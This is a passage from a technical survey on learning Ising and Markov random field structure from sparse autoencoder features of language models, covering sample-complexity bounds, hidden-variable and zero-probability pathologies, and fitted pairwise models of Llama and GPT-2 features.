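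In the example with cancelling effects, the method first detects the influence of x₂ on x₁, but not that of x₃. After adding x₂ to S, it can also detect the direct coupling between x₁ and x₃. Bresler proves that whenever S is missing any neighbours, at least one of them has an influence above a fixed level. Each addition also reduces the uncertainty about u by at least a fixed amount. Because u is binary, it has at most one bit of uncertainty, so S can't grow indefinitely.

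This was the first proof that one can learn any Ising model on n variables, each with at most d neighbours, in time close to n², but the required number of samples grows doubly exponentially in d.

*Learning Graphical Models Using Multiplicative Weights* (Klivans and Meka, 2017) introduces Sparsitron, an algorithm that predicts each feature i from a weighted combination of simple predictors. Every other feature j supplies two predictors, one predicting that i matches j and the other predicting the opposite. All predictors start with equal weights. For each row, the algorithm predicts feature i, compares the prediction with the actual value, and multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger for predictors that pointed in the right direction. The coupling between i and j is proportional to the difference between j's two weights. The algorithm reads the rows one at a time, which suits activations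 too numerous to store.

*Interaction Screening* replaces the logistic loss with a different one. For feature i, the method chooses numbers a_j to minimise the average over rows of

exp(−s_i · the sum over j of a_j·s_j),

plus a penalty on the sizes of the a_j. When every a_j equals the true coupling, the exponential exactly cancels the part of the probability that connects feature i to the others. In the reweighted data, feature i behaves like an independent coin flip, so changing any a_j slightly has no first-order effect on the average. The true couplings are therefore the minimum, apart from sampling error and the effect of the penalty.

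The table shows the sample sizes that published bounds give for 24,576 features, each with three neighbours, when all couplings have size 0.5, all θ_i are zero and the chance of failure is 5%. These values give a width of 1.5. Every bound except Bresler's has an unstated constant, taken here as one. The sample sizes for the other methods follow the comparison by Wu and colleagues.

| Method | Main assumptions | Growth of the sample size | Value in the example | Running time |
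| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ravikumar and colleagues | Incoherence, θ_i = 0 | d³·ln n | 270 | n⁴ |
| *Interaction Screening* | At most d neighbours, θ_i = 0 | max(d, 1/η²)·d³·exp(6λ)·ln(n/ρ) | 11 million | n⁴ |
| Wu and colleagues | Width at most λ | λ²·exp(12λ)·ln(n/ρ)/η⁴ | 31 billion | n² |
| Klivans and Meka | Width at most λ | λ²·exp(12λ)·ln(n/(ρη))/η⁴ | 33 billion | n² |
| Bresler | At most d neighbours | Doubly exponential in d | A number with about 10⁴⁷ digits | n² |

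The proofs show that these numbers of samples are sufficient, but the numbers are a poor guide to which method works best in practice. Wu and colleagues note that a 2017 analysis by Rigollet and Hütter covers the same constrained regression for Ising models with exp(8λ) in place of exp(12λ). This change lowers the number of samples in the example from 31 billion to 77 million, although the algorithm is essentially the same.

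### What every method has to pay

Santhanam and Wainwright approach the problem from the other side and ask how few samples could possibly be enough. They prove that if the number of samples is no larger than the largest of

- ln n / (2η·tanh η),
- (d/8)·ln(n/(8d)), and
- exp(λ/4)·d·η·ln(nd/4 − 1) / (128·exp(3η/2)),

then for any method there is some Ising model with these values of n, d, η and λ whose graph the method gets wrong at least half the time. This holds even if someone tells the method how strong the couplings would be in each possible graph. In the example of the table, the minimum is 22 samples. The gap between 22 and the millions or billions above is a gap in what people have proved, and the true number could lie anywhere between.

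The number of features matters least because it enters only through its logarithm. Multiplying the number of features by a thousand raises ln n from 10 to 17. Each additional feature adds possible neighbours to rule out, but every row contains evidence about all of them.

Strong total coupling requires far more samples. When many neighbours push a feature in the same direction, it almost always matches them, and only the exceptions reveal which neighbours matter. These exceptions become exponentially rarer as the total coupling grows. Bresler quotes a later and stronger version of the third bound, exp(λ)·ln(nd/4 − 1)/(4ηd·exp(η)). With couplings of 1, this version requires at least 2,200 samples if each feature has 10 neighbours and 26 million if each has 20.

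The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of neighbours, d, unless the individual couplings are weak, roughly 1/d or less. But weak couplings are hard to detect, so the first bound then grows as d²·ln n. Santhanam and Wainwright point out that the d³·ln n samples needed by the method of Ravikumar and colleagues are within a factor of d of this limit, though only for models that satisfy the incoherence condition.

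### Higher orders and the noisy parity problem

Klivans and Meka extend Sparsitron to potentials of any order t. To find potentials on three features, the algorithm predicts each feature from all the others and their pairwise products. The number of samples still grows only logarithmically with n, but the exponential factor contains λt instead of λ. The running time for each row grows as n^t because the algorithm updates a weight for every product.

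The method also recovers less than it does in the pairwise case. With this many samples, the guarantee for individual potentials covers only the maximal ones, meaning those whose variables don't all belong to a larger potential. If three features share a triple potential, the guarantee doesn't cover the pair potentials among them. Klivans and Meka can also estimate all the potentials well enough to give every configuration nearly the right probability, but the number of samples then grows as n^(4t), or n¹² for triples.

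The n^t running time may be close to the best possible. In the problem of learning sparse parity with noise, each example consists of random −1/+1 bits and a label that usually equals the product of t − 1 particular bits but is sometimes flipped, and the task is to find those bits. The label and the bits form a Markov random field with a single potential of order t. As with the product s₁s₂s₃ discussed earlier, the variables in any group that omits one of these t variables are independent. A guess that contains all but one of the right bits therefore looks no better than a completely wrong one, so a search can't improve its guess one bit at a time. Klivans and Meka use an argument by Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah to show that a much faster algorithm for learning random fields would also solve this problem much faster.

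Nobody has proved that every algorithm must be this slow. In *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields*, Chandrasekaran and Klivans (2025) cite proven limits for algorithms that use only averages over the data, and other limits that depend on cryptographic assumptions. They also cite algorithms that are somewhat faster than trying every set. For functions of k uniformly random bits without noise, the best one takes time of about n^(0.6k), so the exponent is smaller but still grows with k. In mid-2025, they still described the cost of learning a random field's structure as polynomial in n^t.

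Data from Glauber dynamics avoids the problem. In this process, the variables change one at a time, and each new value is random with probabilities that depend on the current values of the neighbours. In 2024, Gaitonde, Moitra and Mossel showed that an algorithm that observes these changes in sequence can learn a random field of any fixed order in time close to n². It helps that the algorithm sees how one variable behaves while the others stay the same. The result doesn't directly apply to recorded activations, because many SAE features switch at once between successive tokens and the network computes them from new text.

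Parity is undetectable in smaller groups of bits only if the bits are on about half the time. If s₃ is nearly always −1, then w·s₁s₂s₃ is nearly always −w·s₁s₂, which looks like an ordinary pair coupling. Most SAE features are off nearly all the time, so their main obstacle is more likely to be a lack of joint activations than noisy parity.

### Recovering the whole distribution

The graph alone does not determine how likely a particular pattern of activations is. In *Estimating Ising Models in Total Variation Distance*, Daskalakis, Kandiros and Yao (2025) study the harder problem of estimating the whole distribution. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If the distance between the estimated and true distributions is at most 0.1, the estimated probability of any event, such as a given set of features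 being active, is off by at most ten percentage points.

Reaching a distance of ε takes about n²/ε² samples in the worst case, and that many are enough if computing time is unlimited. For 24,576 features and ε = 0.1, this is about 60 billion samples. The number of samples no longer grows logarithmically with n because small errors in hundreds of millions of couplings can add up, even when each is too small to affect the graph.

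The method that reaches this number uses exhaustive search and would never finish. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that pseudolikelihood, which Feinauer and Lucibello used to train their hybrid model, needs about n²/ε² samples for several classes of models with weak interactions. For models of bounded width that satisfy a further regularity condition, it needs n³/ε², compared with n⁸/ε⁴ from Klivans and Meka. With 24,576 features and ε = 0.1, the n³/ε² bound is still more than 10¹⁵ samples. An estimated coupling between two features can therefore be reliable with far fewer samples than the model's probabilities for whole patterns require.

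### Independence tests that sometimes fail

Methods that build the graph from conditional-independence tests need only about n² tests if the distribution is graph-faithful and every test result is correct. Tests on real data are sometimes wrong, and Harviainen, Parviainen and Sharma (2026) study how many errors still allow the graph to be identified with certainty in *Learning Bayesian and Markov Networks with an Unreliable Oracle*.

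The number of wrong independence tests we can tolerate when recovering the graph depends on how densely it is connected. If two features are not neighbours and fixing some set of other features makes them independent, they stay independent when more features are added to that set. In a sparse graph, a missing edge therefore changes the results of a huge number of possible tests, so it can still be detected when a few of them are wrong. In a complete graph, where every pair is joined, removing one edge changes the result of only one test, so a single error is enough to make the two graphs indistinguishable.

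Harviainen and colleagues prove that some sparse graphs can be recovered correctly even when the number of wrong test answers grows exponentially with the number of features. But the number of possible tests also grows exponentially. For a tree with 24,576 features, their bound guarantees the right graph only if at most about one answer in 1.2 billion is wrong, and an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level is wrong far more often. The bound allows for errors in the worst possible places, and it is not tight, so a tree may still be recoverable with more errors.

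Correcting errors takes too much computation to be feasible for a few hundred features, let alone thousands. The paper's algorithm takes time of about 2ⁿ·n^(2k) for n features and k errors. In the worst case, one has to run every possible test even if there is at most one error and only two candidate graphs. Regression has an advantage here because it doesn't turn the evidence about each pair into a yes or no until the end.

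### Using the graph to find what a function depends on

A learned graph can also make it easier to find which features determine a label recorded with them, such as whether the model refused a request. Chandrasekaran and Klivans study the case where the label is a k-junta, a function that depends on only k of the n variables.

When features are correlated, a feature can correlate with the label even if the label doesn't depend on it. For example, if the label depends only on x₁, and x₂ often fires together with x₁, then x₂ also correlates with the label. One can use the graph to rule out such features by measuring each feature's correlation with the label only within rows where its neighbours have particular values. Fixing the neighbours makes the feature independent of everything else, so if the label doesn't depend on the feature, no correlation remains. In the example, x₁ is a neighbour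 of x₂, and fixing x₁ also fixes the label, so x₂ can no longer correlate with it.

A feature that matters could still show no correlation if its effects happen to cancel, as in a parity. Chandrasekaran and Klivans assume small random changes to the θ_i, which make an exact cancellation very unlikely. Under this assumption, the algorithm is efficient when k and d are no larger than about ln n and the width stays bounded. They describe this as the first case in which learning the structure of a random field provably makes it efficient to learn a function on that field. One can also reuse the graph for other labels.

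The method needs enough rows for each combination of neighbour values, and the number of combinations doubles with each added neighbour. It also assumes that the label is an exact function of a few recorded features. A refusal may depend on many features or on something the SAE missed, in which case the guarantee doesn't hold.

### The scale of an SAE dictionary

A dictionary of 24,576 features has about 302 million pairs and 2.5 trillion triples. At four bytes each, the pair couplings take up 1.2 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, and the triple couplings take up about 10 terabytes.

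Computing time grows in the same way. If Sparsitron processes 500 million tokens and performs one operation for each of n^t terms per token, a pairwise model takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 50 minutes on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. With a hundred such processors, triples would take about nine days and potentials of order four would take almost 600 years.

Sparse activations make it much easier to find features that fire together unusually often. If 50 features are active on a token, they form only 19,600 triples, so one can count these and ignore the trillions that don't occur. This method can't find features that fire together less often than expected, because the only evidence for them is missing joint activations.

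Two features that each fire on one token in 10,000 will each fire about 50,000 times in 500 million tokens. If they are independent, they will fire together on one token in 100 million, or about five times in total. The chance that independent features never fire together in this sample is exp(−5), or 0.7%, so a count of zero looks like fairly good evidence against independence for a single pair chosen in advance. But if all 24,576 features were independent and equally rare, about two million of the 302 million pairs would have a count of zero by chance.

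Keeping the expected number of such false alarms below one takes about 2 billion tokens, which is enough only to detect pairs that never fire together. Detecting that a pair fires together half as often as expected takes more than 10 billion. The number of tokens needed also grows with the inverse square of the firing rate, so for features that fire on one token in 100,000, detecting even pairs that never fire together takes about 200 billion.

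An excess of joint activations is far easier to establish than a deficit. If each pair is expected to activate together five times, the expected number of pairs that reach 24 or more by chance is only about 0.25 among all 302 million. A graph learned from rare features will therefore contain many more reliable positive couplings than negative ones, even if the network's features exclude each other as often as they occur together.

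All these counts treat tokens as independent samples. Tokens from the same document share a topic and often repeat whole phrases, so all 24 joint activations could come from a single passage. Counting documents instead of tokens partly protects against this but leaves far fewer than 500 million samples.

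## How locality is lost: unobserved variables and deterministic features

The sample bounds in the previous section assume that the table has a column for every relevant variable and that every combination of values has a positive probability. Recorded features usually violate both assumptions. An SAE misses some of what a network represents. Its features are also all functions of the same activation vector, so many combinations of their values can never occur. As a result, a set of features may have no short list of local potentials, even if the process behind them is local.

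### Leaving out a variable

In a star graph, one variable (the hub) is a neighbour of all the others (the leaves), which have no other neighbours. If a hub h and its four leaves s₁ to s₄ each equal −1 or +1, with a coupling of 1 between the hub and each leaf, the log-probability is h·(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) minus a constant. Four pair potentials therefore describe the whole distribution.

Now suppose nobody recorded the hub. The probability of a pattern of leaves is the sum of its probabilities for h = −1 and h = +1. With S = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄, its logarithm is

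ln(exp(S) + exp(−S)) − ln Z,

which has the same form as the contribution of a hidden unit in a restricted Boltzmann machine. In the zero-sum gauge, each of the six pairs of leaves has a coupling of 0.41, and all four leaves share a fourth-order potential of −0.25. The leaves were not neighbours before, but now they form a clique. With 20 leaves, the number of potentials can rise from 20 to 524,287.

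In any graph, summing out a variable replaces all the potentials that contain it with a single function of its neighbours, which generally joins those neighbours into one clique. If the omitted variables are connected to one another, the function depends on every recorded variable next to any of them. The language of a document probably influences thousands of features, so leaving it out of the table could join all of those features into one clique.

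Bresler, Koehler and Moitra (2018) prove a converse in *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization*. Hidden units with at most r connections each can reproduce any distribution over binary variables whose potentials have order r or less. A fourth-order potential among recorded features could therefore come from a direct interaction among the four or from a shared cause that nobody recorded. Features with no potential between them may also share unrecorded causes. In one of the paper's examples, two hidden units connect to the same two visible units, one with weights 1 and 1 and the other with weights −1 and 1. The hidden units' effects cancel exactly, so the visible units are independent.

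### Learning from an incomplete table

Bresler and colleagues give an algorithm that handles hidden units when all weights and biases are non-negative. For a given visible unit i, it looks for the other visible units that share a hidden unit with i. It measures how often i is on in the rows where a chosen set of other units are all on. Adding a unit to the set can only raise this frequency, and the increase gets smaller as the set grows. The algorithm keeps adding the unit that raises the frequency most, and the resulting set must contain every unit that shares a hidden unit with i. If the number of connections and the sizes of the weights are bounded, the running time is close to n² and the number of samples needed grows as ln n.

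Without the sign restriction, the problem is as hard as noisy parity, because by the converse above, a few hidden units can produce the single high-order potential of a noisy parity. If noisy parity is as hard as most researchers believe, the exponent of the running time must grow with the number of connections per hidden unit. This holds even if the number of hidden units stays fixed as n grows, and even if the algorithm only has to approximate the probabilities, not recover the structure.

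Non-negative weights rule out this case because two visible units connected to the same hidden unit then always have a positive pair potential, which the contributions of other hidden units can't cancel. *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines with Arbitrary External Fields* (2019) shows that this remains true when the biases can have any sign. But SAE features are unlikely to satisfy the non-negativity condition, because features for different weekdays, for example, tend to exclude each other.

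In *From Boltzmann Machines to Neural Networks and Back Again*, Goel, Klivans and Koehler (2020) allow weights of both signs but limit their total size. They show that the best prediction of one visible unit from the others is exactly the output of a two-layer neural network, which they approximate with a polynomial. The polynomial's degree depends mainly on the total weight into each hidden unit. If that total is at most 1 for every unit, they expect a running time of about n^(ln d) for d connections per hidden unit, instead of n^d. With 100 connections, the exponent falls from 100 to about 5, ignoring constants. They also prove that the method cannot be improved much in general if noisy parity is hard to learn.

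Hidden variables that connect to one another can make the problem harder still. In *The Complexity of Distinguishing Markov Random Fields*, Bogdanov, Mossel and Vadhan consider binary models with pair potentials and at most three neighbours per variable. An algorithm receives two complete models with clearly different distributions over the recorded variables, plus samples from one of them, and must decide which model the samples came from. No efficient algorithm can always do this unless NP = RP, which would give efficient randomised algorithms for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have none. The proof builds a model whose hidden variables simulate a logic circuit, so that the recorded variables are spread almost evenly over the inputs for which the circuit outputs 1.

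A trained network produces its activations efficiently, but there may be no efficient way to sample from these models. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore also consider models that can be sampled efficiently. An algorithm that worked for all of those would break every pseudorandom generator, a type of program whose output no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. These are worst-case results, so they don't establish that tables of real features are this hard.

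### Combinations that never occur

An SAE feature switches on when the activation vector crosses a particular hyperplane. In the smallest version of GPT-2, activation vectors have 768 entries, and the hyperplanes of an SAE with 24,576 features divide that 768-dimensional space into at most about 2⁴⁹²⁴ regions. So at most about 2⁴⁹²⁴ of the 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ on/off patterns can occur. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem doesn't apply, because it requires every pattern to have positive probability.

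Impossible patterns are sometimes harmless. If a "Wednesday" feature is active only when a "weekday" feature is, a pair potential of minus infinity on the forbidden combination expresses the rule. The trouble starts when a pattern is impossible although each of its local pieces is possible. Moussouris's counterexample to the theorem without positivity is of this kind. It has four binary variables in a ring, where x₁ is a neighbour of x₂, x₂ of x₃, x₃ of x₄, and x₄ of x₁. Eight configurations have probability 1/8 each:

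0000, 0001, 0011, 0111, 1111, 1110, 1100, 1000.

The distribution has the Markov property on the ring. For example, if x₂ = 0 and x₄ = 0, only 0000 and 1000 remain, so x₃ must be 0 and x₁ can't depend on it. Every other way of fixing two opposite variables also determines at least one of the remaining two. But no set of pair potentials on the ring gives this distribution. Each neighbouring pair takes all four values 00, 01, 10 and 11 somewhere in the list, so all the pair potentials must be finite. A sum of finite potentials would give all 16 configurations a positive probability, including the eight that never occur.

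Pair potentials can come arbitrarily close, however. With −1/+1 variables, take

ln P = β·(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ − s₄s₁) − ln Z.

The expression in brackets is 2 for the eight listed configurations and −2 for the others. At β = 2, the other eight together have a probability of 0.03%, and this falls towards zero as β grows, so no finite β is best. *On the toric algebra of graphical models* uses this example to show that a maximum-likelihood fit may not exist. Couplings fitted to such data will depend on when training stopped or how strong the penalty was.

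Another distribution in that paper gives probability 1/4 to each of 0100, 0111, 1001 and 1010. It also has the Markov property on the ring, but models with only ring potentials can't approximate it arbitrarily well. These four configurations contain the same neighbouring pairs, equally often, as 0101, 0110, 1000 and 1011, so in any such model the product of the first four probabilities equals the product of the other four. The same equality holds for any limit of such models, but here the first product is 1/256 and the second is zero.

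*Factorization of Discrete Probability Distributions* (Geiger, Meek and Sturmfels, 2013) gives the exact conditions under which a distribution with zeros is still a product of local factors, where a factor may be zero. First, every impossible configuration must contain a clique pattern that never occurs. Moussouris's example violates this condition. Second, the probabilities must satisfy a set of product equations like the one above. Checking these equations is rarely practical. *On the toric algebra of graphical models* describes a graph on 2n binary variables for which one necessary equation has 2ⁿ probabilities on each side, or about a million for 40 variables.

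Deterministic features also make it unclear which variables are neighbours. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and x₃ usually matches them. Once either x₁ or x₂ is known, the other gives no further information about x₃. A method that joins two variables only if they are dependent given all the others would therefore leave x₃ isolated, even though x₃ depends on both. *Factored space models* (2024) gives a similar example with a list of numbers, their mean, and a noisy measurement of the mean. Once either the list or the mean is known, the other gives no further information about the measurement.

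A variable's Markov boundary is the smallest set of variables that makes it independent of all the rest. *Efficient Bayesian network structure learning via local Markov boundary search* (2021) notes that this set is unique if every configuration has positive probability, but not in general. In the example, both {x₁} and {x₂} are Markov boundaries of x₃. Such cases may not be rare among SAE features, which are deterministic by construction. Almost every choice of probabilities in a directed network of binary variables gives a graph-faithful distribution, but *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) points out that deterministic variables frequently break this property in practice.

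### What noise and binarising repair

An investigator can make every pattern possible by flipping each recorded value with a small probability. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem then applies, but the noise may change the graph. Moussouris's distribution keeps its graph. Flipping 1% of its values gives exactly a ring of pair potentials, three with coupling 0.98 and one with −0.98. Flipping 0.1% gives couplings of size 1.55, so their size depends on how much noise the investigator added.

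The repair fails for the distribution on 0100, 0111, 1001 and 1010. Flipping 1% of the values produces third-order potentials of size 0.97 on {x₁, x₃, x₄} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}, along with a pair potential on x₁ and x₂, so every variable becomes a neighbour of every other. The table now contains only noisy copies of the original variables, so the originals are unobserved, and summing them out can make neighbours of all the variables that were connected to them.

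The exact strengths of 24,576 features lie on a surface of at most 768 dimensions, so they have no probability density in the full space and no log-density to expand. Binarising solves this problem by recording only whether each feature is active. Every on/off pattern then has an ordinary probability, though for most patterns it is zero. Choosing at most 768 features with linearly independent directions removes the geometric cause of these zeros, because every pattern then corresponds to some activation vector. However, the network may never produce some of those vectors, and this choice leaves out at least 23,808 features. Binarising also discards the strengths, which can create new dependencies, just as omitting a variable can.

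### Coarse summaries of a local system

An investigator might instead replace groups of features with summaries, such as whether most features in a group are active. Physicists do something similar with block-spin transformations. They start with an Ising model on a grid where only adjacent spins are coupled, divide the grid into blocks, and replace each block with its majority, its average or one selected spin. Most assumed that the block spins would again follow a model with well-behaved potentials.

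Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992), in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, prove that this can be false. Their theorem concerns infinite grids of two or more dimensions with strong couplings, which physicists call low temperature. The potentials may have any order and range, as long as the sizes of all those containing a given spin have a finite sum. No such potentials exist for several transformations, including keeping one spin per block, averaging over blocks with an even side length, and taking the majority in 7 × 7 blocks on a two-dimensional grid. The proof doesn't cover majorities in 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 blocks, but van Enter and colleagues think the obstacle is only technical.

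If the sizes of the potentials have a finite sum, those that reach far from a spin add up to very little, so distant block spins should have almost no influence on it once all the nearby ones are fixed. This can fail when we keep every second spin in each direction of a two-dimensional grid and fix the kept spins around a central one in an alternating pattern of plus and minus. Each dropped spin in this region then has either no kept neighbours or two with opposite signs, whose effects cancel. The dropped spins have no preferred sign, but their strong couplings make most of them agree with one another. Kept spins outside the region can tip them towards plus or minus, and so influence the spin at the centre, however large the region is.

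The complete alternating pattern has probability zero on an infinite grid, but the proof still works because patterns that match it over a large finite region have positive probability. Binarising variables can also leave a distribution without well-behaved potentials. Van Enter and colleagues' examples include a Gaussian model of a crystal in which only the sign of each atom's displacement is recorded.

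On a finite grid, we can expand the logarithm of the block spins' distribution into a sum of potentials as long as every configuration has positive probability. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to a neural network, but the network's potentials may likewise fail to shrink with distance or order.

A star graph with 1,000 leaves illustrates this. Each leaf has a coupling of 1 to an unrecorded hub, which represents the dropped spins. If 500 of 999 leaves are plus and 499 are minus, the remaining leaf is plus with probability 79%. Flipping any one of the 500 plus leaves lowers this to 21%, and the probabilities would be the same for a million leaves split as evenly. No cutoff on distance or on the number of neighbours would capture this effect. But such an even split is extremely rare, because about 88% of the leaves usually match the hub. In the usual case, flipping one leaf has almost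 no effect on the others, so a truncated model could look accurate on ordinary data and fail on unusual patterns.

Physicists have tried to keep the potentials by excluding such patterns. Van Enter's later review, *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce*, describes "almost Gibbsian" distributions, in which the influence of distant spins fades for a set of patterns with total probability one. Some block-spin distributions meet this weaker condition, but others do not.

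### When locality survives

The simplest remedy is to record the missing variable. With a column for the hub, the four-leaf star again needs only four pair potentials, and the leaves are independent among rows with the same hub value. For a language model, this could mean adding a column for the document's language or topic. But conditioning on the complete activation vector is too much, because it fixes every SAE feature and leaves no distribution to describe.

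When the missing variable cannot be recorded, less locality is lost if the couplings are weak. If the couplings in the four-leaf star are 0.2 instead of 1, omitting the hub gives pair couplings of 0.036 and a fourth-order potential of −0.0026. The fourth-order potential is then 7% of the size of a pair coupling, down from 60%. Bulso and Roudi likewise found that small weights favour low-order potentials.

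For infinite systems, van Enter and colleagues list several transformations that provably have well-behaved potentials when the couplings are weak. *Renormalization Group Transformations under strong mixing conditions* studies systems whose distant parts are nearly independent and finds that the failure to obtain such potentials sometimes results from choosing the wrong block size. But van Enter's review cites specially designed transformations that fail no matter how weak the couplings are. It also describes cases where keeping one spin per block fails at first, but repeating the step enough times restores well-behaved potentials.

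Chains and trees with few branches are also fairly safe from losing locality. Omitting a variable from a chain joins only its two neighbours, so the remaining variables still form a chain. Trees also stay local when some configurations are impossible. They are decomposable graphs, meaning that every ring of four or more variables has a shortcut across it. If a distribution has every independence that such a graph implies, it is a product of clique factors even when some configurations have probability zero.

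The Hammersley-Clifford theorem can also hold on other kinds of graph when some probabilities are zero, if the constraints have the right form. *Generalisation of the Hammersley-Clifford Theorem on Bipartite Graphs* (2014) proves this for bipartite graphs, whose variables split into two groups with edges only between the groups. In that result, each variable takes one of four values arranged in a circle, and neighbouring variables must take adjacent values. The ring in Moussouris's counterexample is also bipartite, so the form of the constraints matters as well as the graph.

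Gaussian variables avoid high orders altogether. Omitting one still joins its neighbours, but never creates a potential above order two.

Biologists routinely learn trees with hidden variables when they reconstruct how species evolved, since nobody can observe the ancestors. Efficient methods exist if each connection is neither too weak nor too close to deterministic. Without these conditions, learning even a tree can be as hard as learning noisy parity, as *Learning to Sample from Censored Markov Random Fields* (2021) notes. For weak couplings, the paper gives an algorithm that works on any graph, whichever variables are missing. It learns to generate samples resembling the recorded data, but it does not produce a list of potentials that a person can read.

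## Pairwise models fitted to real activations

Researchers can fit a pairwise model to a network's features, though omitted variables and impossible patterns make it uncertain whether the model will mean anything. In 2026, Bhalla and colleagues fitted one to a language model's SAE features to find groups that jointly represent one concept, such as the days of the week. Neuroscientists have fitted the same kind of model to recordings of living neurons since 2006, and their experience helps in judging what the couplings can show.

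### An Ising model of SAE features

Bhalla and colleagues fit the couplings by pseudolikelihood, with a penalty that keeps them small. They set the penalty's strength using a criterion that balances quality of fit against the number of couplings. They then use an algorithm to sort the features into groups, with strong couplings within groups and weak ones between them. The algorithm uses only the absolute size of each coupling, so two features that exclude each other can end up in the same group. Finally, they check that the activations within a group vary in only a few directions, as they should if the features describe a single curve or surface.

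They tested the method on artificial data with 48 known structures, consisting of six versions each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was a 128-dimensional vector, the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen structures. They trained SAEs with 512 features on two million of these vectors. The blocks in the couplings matched the true structures most clearly when the SAE had about 8 to 16 active features per input. With fewer active features, the SAE used the same features for several structures, and with more, the blocks broke into fragments.

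This test was easier than real text in one respect. The researchers chose the four structures at random, so the presence of one gave almost no information about the others. In real text, concepts also appear together because they belong to the same topic. The main reason to fit an Ising model instead of counting joint activations is to filter out such indirect correlations, and the artificial data contained hardly any.

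### What the signs mean

The sign of a coupling depends on how the SAE divides up a concept. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Name | How the features represent the concept | Size of the group | Couplings within the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capture | The same few features are active whenever the concept appears | About the number of dimensions the concept occupies | Mostly positive |
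| Shattering | Each feature covers its own part, such as one weekday | Much larger | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Several overlapping features cover each part | Much larger | Mixed |

A negative coupling between two weekday features is therefore evidence that they belong together, not that they are unrelated.

However, a negative coupling can also come from the design of the SAE. The artificial test used TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest activations for each input and set the rest to zero. If exactly k features are always active, the sum of s_i·s_j over all pairs is the same for every pattern, so adding the same number to every coupling changes no probability. The data can therefore show that one coupling is larger than another, but not whether either is positive or negative.

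Pseudolikelihood fitting tends to resolve this ambiguity in favour of negative couplings. Because the number of active features is fixed, the states of all the other features determine whether the remaining one is active. Equal negative couplings between all pairs reproduce this constraint. Without a penalty they would grow without limit, so how negative they become depends partly on the penalty. Bhalla and colleagues mention the fixed number of active features as a reason not to use a Gaussian model, but they don't discuss its effect on the couplings' signs.

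### The structures found in Llama

For the language model, the researchers used activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs of five types on 500 million tokens of text and ran the search on one of them, a BatchTopK model with 32,768 features. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch (here 64 per token) but lets the number vary between tokens, so the problem with the signs should be milder.

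The search recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which the researchers already knew from labelled examples. It also found a group they had not been looking for, which responds to the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. This is the best evidence that the method can suggest new hypotheses, but the researchers did not test whether this group has a causal role. They tested only five other structures, by moving activations along curves they had found from labelled prompts.

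The paper doesn't report how many features or tokens were used in the Ising fit for Llama, so readers can't compare the fit with the sample bounds for structure learning. A fit to all 32,768 features would have about 537 million couplings. The paper also doesn't report how well the fitted model predicts activation patterns. If the pairwise model describes the whole distribution poorly, the groups can still be useful, but the individual couplings are less trustworthy.

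### Simple counting did about as well

Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with four simpler measures of similarity between two features:

- the angle between their directions in the decoder,
- the correlation between the strengths of their activations,
- their pointwise mutual information, which compares how often they fire together with how often they would if they were independent,
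- conditional co-activation, the probability that one is active given that the other is.

Each measure was tested on nine features, the three most relevant to each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature), to see whether it grouped them by concept. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the groups most clearly. Decoder directions and correlations between strengths did not reveal the groups.

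It makes sense that decoder directions failed, because features for different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. The success of conditional co-activation weakens the case for the Ising model, because conditional co-activation only requires counting. But the comparison used nine features from three unrelated concepts, which left little room for the Ising model to do better. It should do better when two features are correlated only because both depend on a third, and this comparison may not have included such a case.

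Simple measures can even be more accurate when data are scarce. Ngampruetikorn, Sachdeva and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring couplings in networks across order-disorder phase transitions*, generated samples from Ising models with known positive couplings on random graphs. They tried to identify the coupled pairs from either the raw correlations or couplings fitted with a mean-field approximation. With 2,000 samples, the raw correlations were better at every coupling strength. With 10,000 samples, the fitted couplings were better when the true couplings were strong enough to align most of the variables. Nearly all the variables are then correlated with each other, so a raw correlation is weak evidence that two of them interact directly. The mean-field approximation is cruder than pseudolikelihood, so fitting could become worthwhile at a different point for SAE features.

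### Why the authors call it a workaround

The method works best when the features of a concept either all fire together or all exclude one another. Bhalla and colleagues found that the features of the SAEs they trained on Llama do neither. Reconstructing a concept took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupied, and the couplings within a group had mixed signs, a pattern they call dilution. Many features also responded to more than one thing, which made the groups even less distinct. They therefore describe grouping features after training as "a workaround, not a solution", and argue for new methods that look for whole curves and surfaces from the start.

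Treating the couplings as facts about Llama is also a problem, because individual features matched poorly between different SAEs trained on the same layer. How position varies along a particular curve, such as the one for days, was much more consistent across the SAEs. A table of couplings between individual features therefore describes only one SAE, and training another could produce a different table. The groups are more likely to stay the same, though the comparison between SAEs did not test them directly.

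### Interactions in the decoder

An Ising coupling describes only which features fire together, not what happens in the network when they do. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) builds a different kind of interaction into the SAE's decoder.

An ordinary decoder adds up one vector for each active feature. If a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature are both active, it can only add the vector for "star" to the vector for "coffee". It has no way to represent the additional meaning of "Starbucks" unless the SAE has a separate feature for it. PolySAE adds vectors for pairs and triples:

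x̂ = b + Σ a_i·z_i + λ₂·Σ b_ij·z_i·z_j + λ₃·Σ c_ijk·z_i·z_j·z_k,

where x̂ is the reconstructed activation vector, z_i is the strength of feature i, and a_i, b_ij and c_ijk are vectors. Each product is zero whenever one of its features is off. Every entry of x̂ is therefore a sum of potentials of order three or less, in the gauge where the reference is "all features off".

With 16,384 features, there are 134 million pairs, far too many to learn a separate vector for each. PolySAE instead builds all the pair vectors from a small number of shared patterns (64 for GPT-2 small), so the extra terms add only about 3% to the parameter count.

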